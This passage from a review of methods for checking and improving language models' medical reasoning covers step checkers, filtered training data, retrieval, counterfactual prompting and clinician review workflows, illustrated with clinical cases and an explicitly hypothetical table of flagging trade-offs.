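A step reward is only as good as the checker that assigns it. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 6,500 sound chains of thought and 6,500 matching chains with planted errors, which physicians had reviewed. In one faulty chain, the model invents a result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of an immature teratoma.

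The *Med-PRM* checker caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also flagged many correct ones. A checker that Zheng and colleagues trained on similar planted errors caught 75.7% and wrongly flagged only 2.0% of the sound reasoning chains. It caught 97.5% of the numerical errors, but only 67.2% of the false medical facts and 53.4% of the steps affected by a missing prerequisite. MedGemma's remark about clubbing is an example of a false medical fact. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

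The researchers also used this checker to weight the votes among 64 answers to each question, which raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points over a simple majority vote. A checker that is good at finding faulty steps can therefore do little for accuracy, perhaps because many faulty chains of reasoning still end in the right answer.

### Training on filtered reasoning

Developers can also collect reasoning written by other models, discard or repair the poor examples, and train on the result. In *ReasonMed*, Sun, Qian and colleagues reduced 1.75 million reasoning paths to 370,000 examples this way, correcting steps that a verifier had marked as error-prone.

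*MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) checked whether filtering selects better reasons. Three models worked through 10,400 hospital admissions in four stages: extracting symptoms, ranking diagnoses, revising the ranking after laboratory results and predicting the discharge codes. At each stage, a program compared the model's answer with WikiDoc, an online medical encyclopaedia, or with the patient's recorded outcome. If the best of 30 attempts scored too low, the model tried again, for up to four rounds.

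Training on the accepted reasoning improved predictions. The researchers' main measure was macro-F1, which gives rare discharge codes the same weight as common ones. Qwen3-32B's macro-F1 rose from 13.1 to 20.9 with this training, and to 16.6 with training on the same cases and codes without the reasoning.

The filtering did not produce better rationales. Two clinicians on the team rated rationales from 42 admissions without knowing which had come from the verifier loop. They counted a rationale as valid if the patient's notes supported its facts and those facts supported the diagnosis. About 92% of the diagnosis-stage rationales were valid, with or without the loop. The rate was an estimated 1.2 percentage points lower with the loop (95% interval from 8.3 points lower to 7.1 points higher). In both groups, only 67% of the coding-stage rationales supported the specific discharge code. The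 verifier's scores did not predict the clinicians' ratings.

This is less surprising given what the verifier checked. A ranking passed if the confirmed diagnosis came first or second, whatever reason the model gave. At the symptom stage, the verifier compared the model's list with the disease's typical symptoms, so an accurate description of an unusual patient could score lower than a textbook description. Such a filter might even favour invented findings, like the fever in the gallstone example from *CURE-Med*.

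The clinicians rated only the reason for the top-ranked diagnosis, so a false reason for rejecting another disease would not have affected the 92%. They also rated explanations from the model that generated the training data, not from the models trained on it, so it is unknown whether the training made those models' explanations sounder.

### Looking up medical sources

With retrieval, a system searches a medical library and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. This could correct MedGemma's claim about clubbing, since a review of clubbing would list pulmonary fibrosis among its causes. But the system has to look up that claim, and it may never do so if the model is wrongly confident in rejecting an option.

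Retrieval alone does not ensure that a model uses the passages well. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, small models with standard retrieval methods still left 12 to 18% of their claims without a supporting citation. In *FaithMed*, retrieving passages before answering raised average accuracy from 38.3% to 40.3% in the smaller model and from 49.9% to 50.1% in the larger one.

A claim that is true in general can also be wrong for a particular patient. Zhang and colleagues describe a 12-year-old with leprosy who had four numb patches of skin. A model with access to search correctly stated that the World Health Organization's treatment includes three drugs, but it then chose the adult regimen for multibacillary leprosy, the more extensive form, which starts at six patches. The child had the milder, paucibacillary form. A model trained with *FaithMed* compared the number of patches with the guideline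 and chose two drugs.

The preferred answer is out of date. Since 2018, the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms, with a shorter course for the milder one. The first model's choice of drugs is therefore defensible today, although its classification and the adult regimen are still wrong. Retrieval can bring in old advice as easily as new, so a clinician has to check both the date of the source and whether its advice fits the patient.

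### Asking what would be different

Counterfactual prompting means asking a model to reconsider a case with something changed. For the former smoker, one could ask, "If he had no clubbing, would lung cancer be less likely?" or "If he had pulmonary fibrosis, would you expect clubbing?" The second question is more useful here because it makes the model estimate how common clubbing is in pulmonary fibrosis, which its explanation had got wrong.

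You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built this into a system in which several copies of a model play different specialists. The system proposes three diagnoses. Each specialist then edits findings that support them, for example by changing "fever" to "no fever", and measures the effect:

probability gap = |probability of the original diagnosis − probability of the diagnosis after the edit|

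The specialists discuss the results until at least three-quarters agree, or a judge model decides. In one case, a man's lungs had filled with fluid after a brain haemorrhage. The lung specialist first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, from the frothy secretions and crackles. It later noted that these findings are not specific to that syndrome and switched to the correct diagnosis, fluid in the lungs caused by the brain injury.

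The gap can be zero even when the finding was decisive, for example if an edit changes the model's answer from 90% confidence in cancer to 90% confidence in fibrosis. The system partly compensates by also taking into account how different the two diagnoses are.

Accuracy improved in all seven models tested. The reported gain over ordinary step-by-step prompting was 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.2% for m1, a small medical model. When the researchers removed the edits in a test on 30 cases, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of about six cases.

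Two physicians on the team also rated 12 pairs of explanations from those two models. Both models had the right diagnosis in half the pairs and the wrong one in the other half, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in ratings. The physicians trusted the counterfactual explanation more in 66.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one more in 16.7%. They found four incorrect causal attributions in the counterfactual explanations and seven in the ordinary ones. But they still recorded factual errors in 37.5% of their assessments of the counterfactual explanations, and found four omissions in them, compared with three in the ordinary ones.

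These ratings suggest that the reasoning became somewhat sounder, but a difference of three causal errors could easily be due to chance. The physicians also found the counterfactual explanations more concise and better organised, which may have increased their trust. Like the deletion tests described earlier, the method compares a model's answers only with each other. If the model wrongly rules out fibrosis as a cause of clubbing, it will rate fibrosis as more likely when the clubbing is deleted, and the gap will appear to confirm the false link. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee correct reasoning without outside knowledge.

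### Arranging the clinician's work

A physician could write down her own differential diagnosis before reading the model's. She could then compare the two, and may be less likely to adopt a persuasive explanation at once. This would probably work best if she did not give the model her list, since Everett and colleagues found that a model given the physician's list is far more likely to repeat it.

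That finding concerns the independence of the model's opinion and does not show whether physicians reject more false links. The trials by Qazi and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues do not show this either, because neither compared physicians who committed first with physicians who did not. Committing first could also make a physician attached to her list and lead her to reject correct advice.

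Another option is to show the evidence against a diagnosis beside the evidence for it. For the woman with suspected pulmonary embolism, the evidence against should have included her fever and green sputum. The radiology experiment did not test this design, because its list of five diagnoses gave reasons for each diagnosis but not reasons against the first.

The model would also have to fill in the second column correctly. If it ignored the fever when it made the diagnosis, it may leave the fever out of the column too. MedGemma gave its false sentence as evidence against a diagnosis, so a second column can add false links as well as expose them.

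A system can also withhold its answer and refer the case to a clinician when a check fails. Wang and colleagues tested such a rule, which included their counter-evidence probe, but they used examination questions and had no clinicians to handle the referrals. The closest randomised evidence is the trial in which coloured accuracy warnings improved physicians' reasoning. However, those physicians worked through every case themselves, and the warnings were not based on a check of each link.

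A hospital that uses referral must also decide how readily its checker should raise an alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations contain a false link, and the hospital can choose between two settings. These figures are invented, although the first setting performs similarly to the checker Zheng and colleagues trained.

| | Cautious about flagging | Quick to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsound explanations flagged | 75% | 90% |
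| Share of sound explanations flagged | 2% | 30% |
| False links caught | 75 | 90 |
| False links missed | 25 | 10 |
| False alarms | 18 | 270 |
| Explanations to review | 93 | 360 |

The second setting catches 15 more false links but raises 252 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra false link. This may be worthwhile if the explanations guide cancer treatment and the hospital has enough physicians to review them.

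The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every real error the checker flags. With the second setting, three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, so she may start to dismiss flags. If she recognised 95% of the flagged real errors with the first setting but only 80% with the second, she would find about 71 with the first and 72 with the second, and would have to read almost four times as many explanations with the second.
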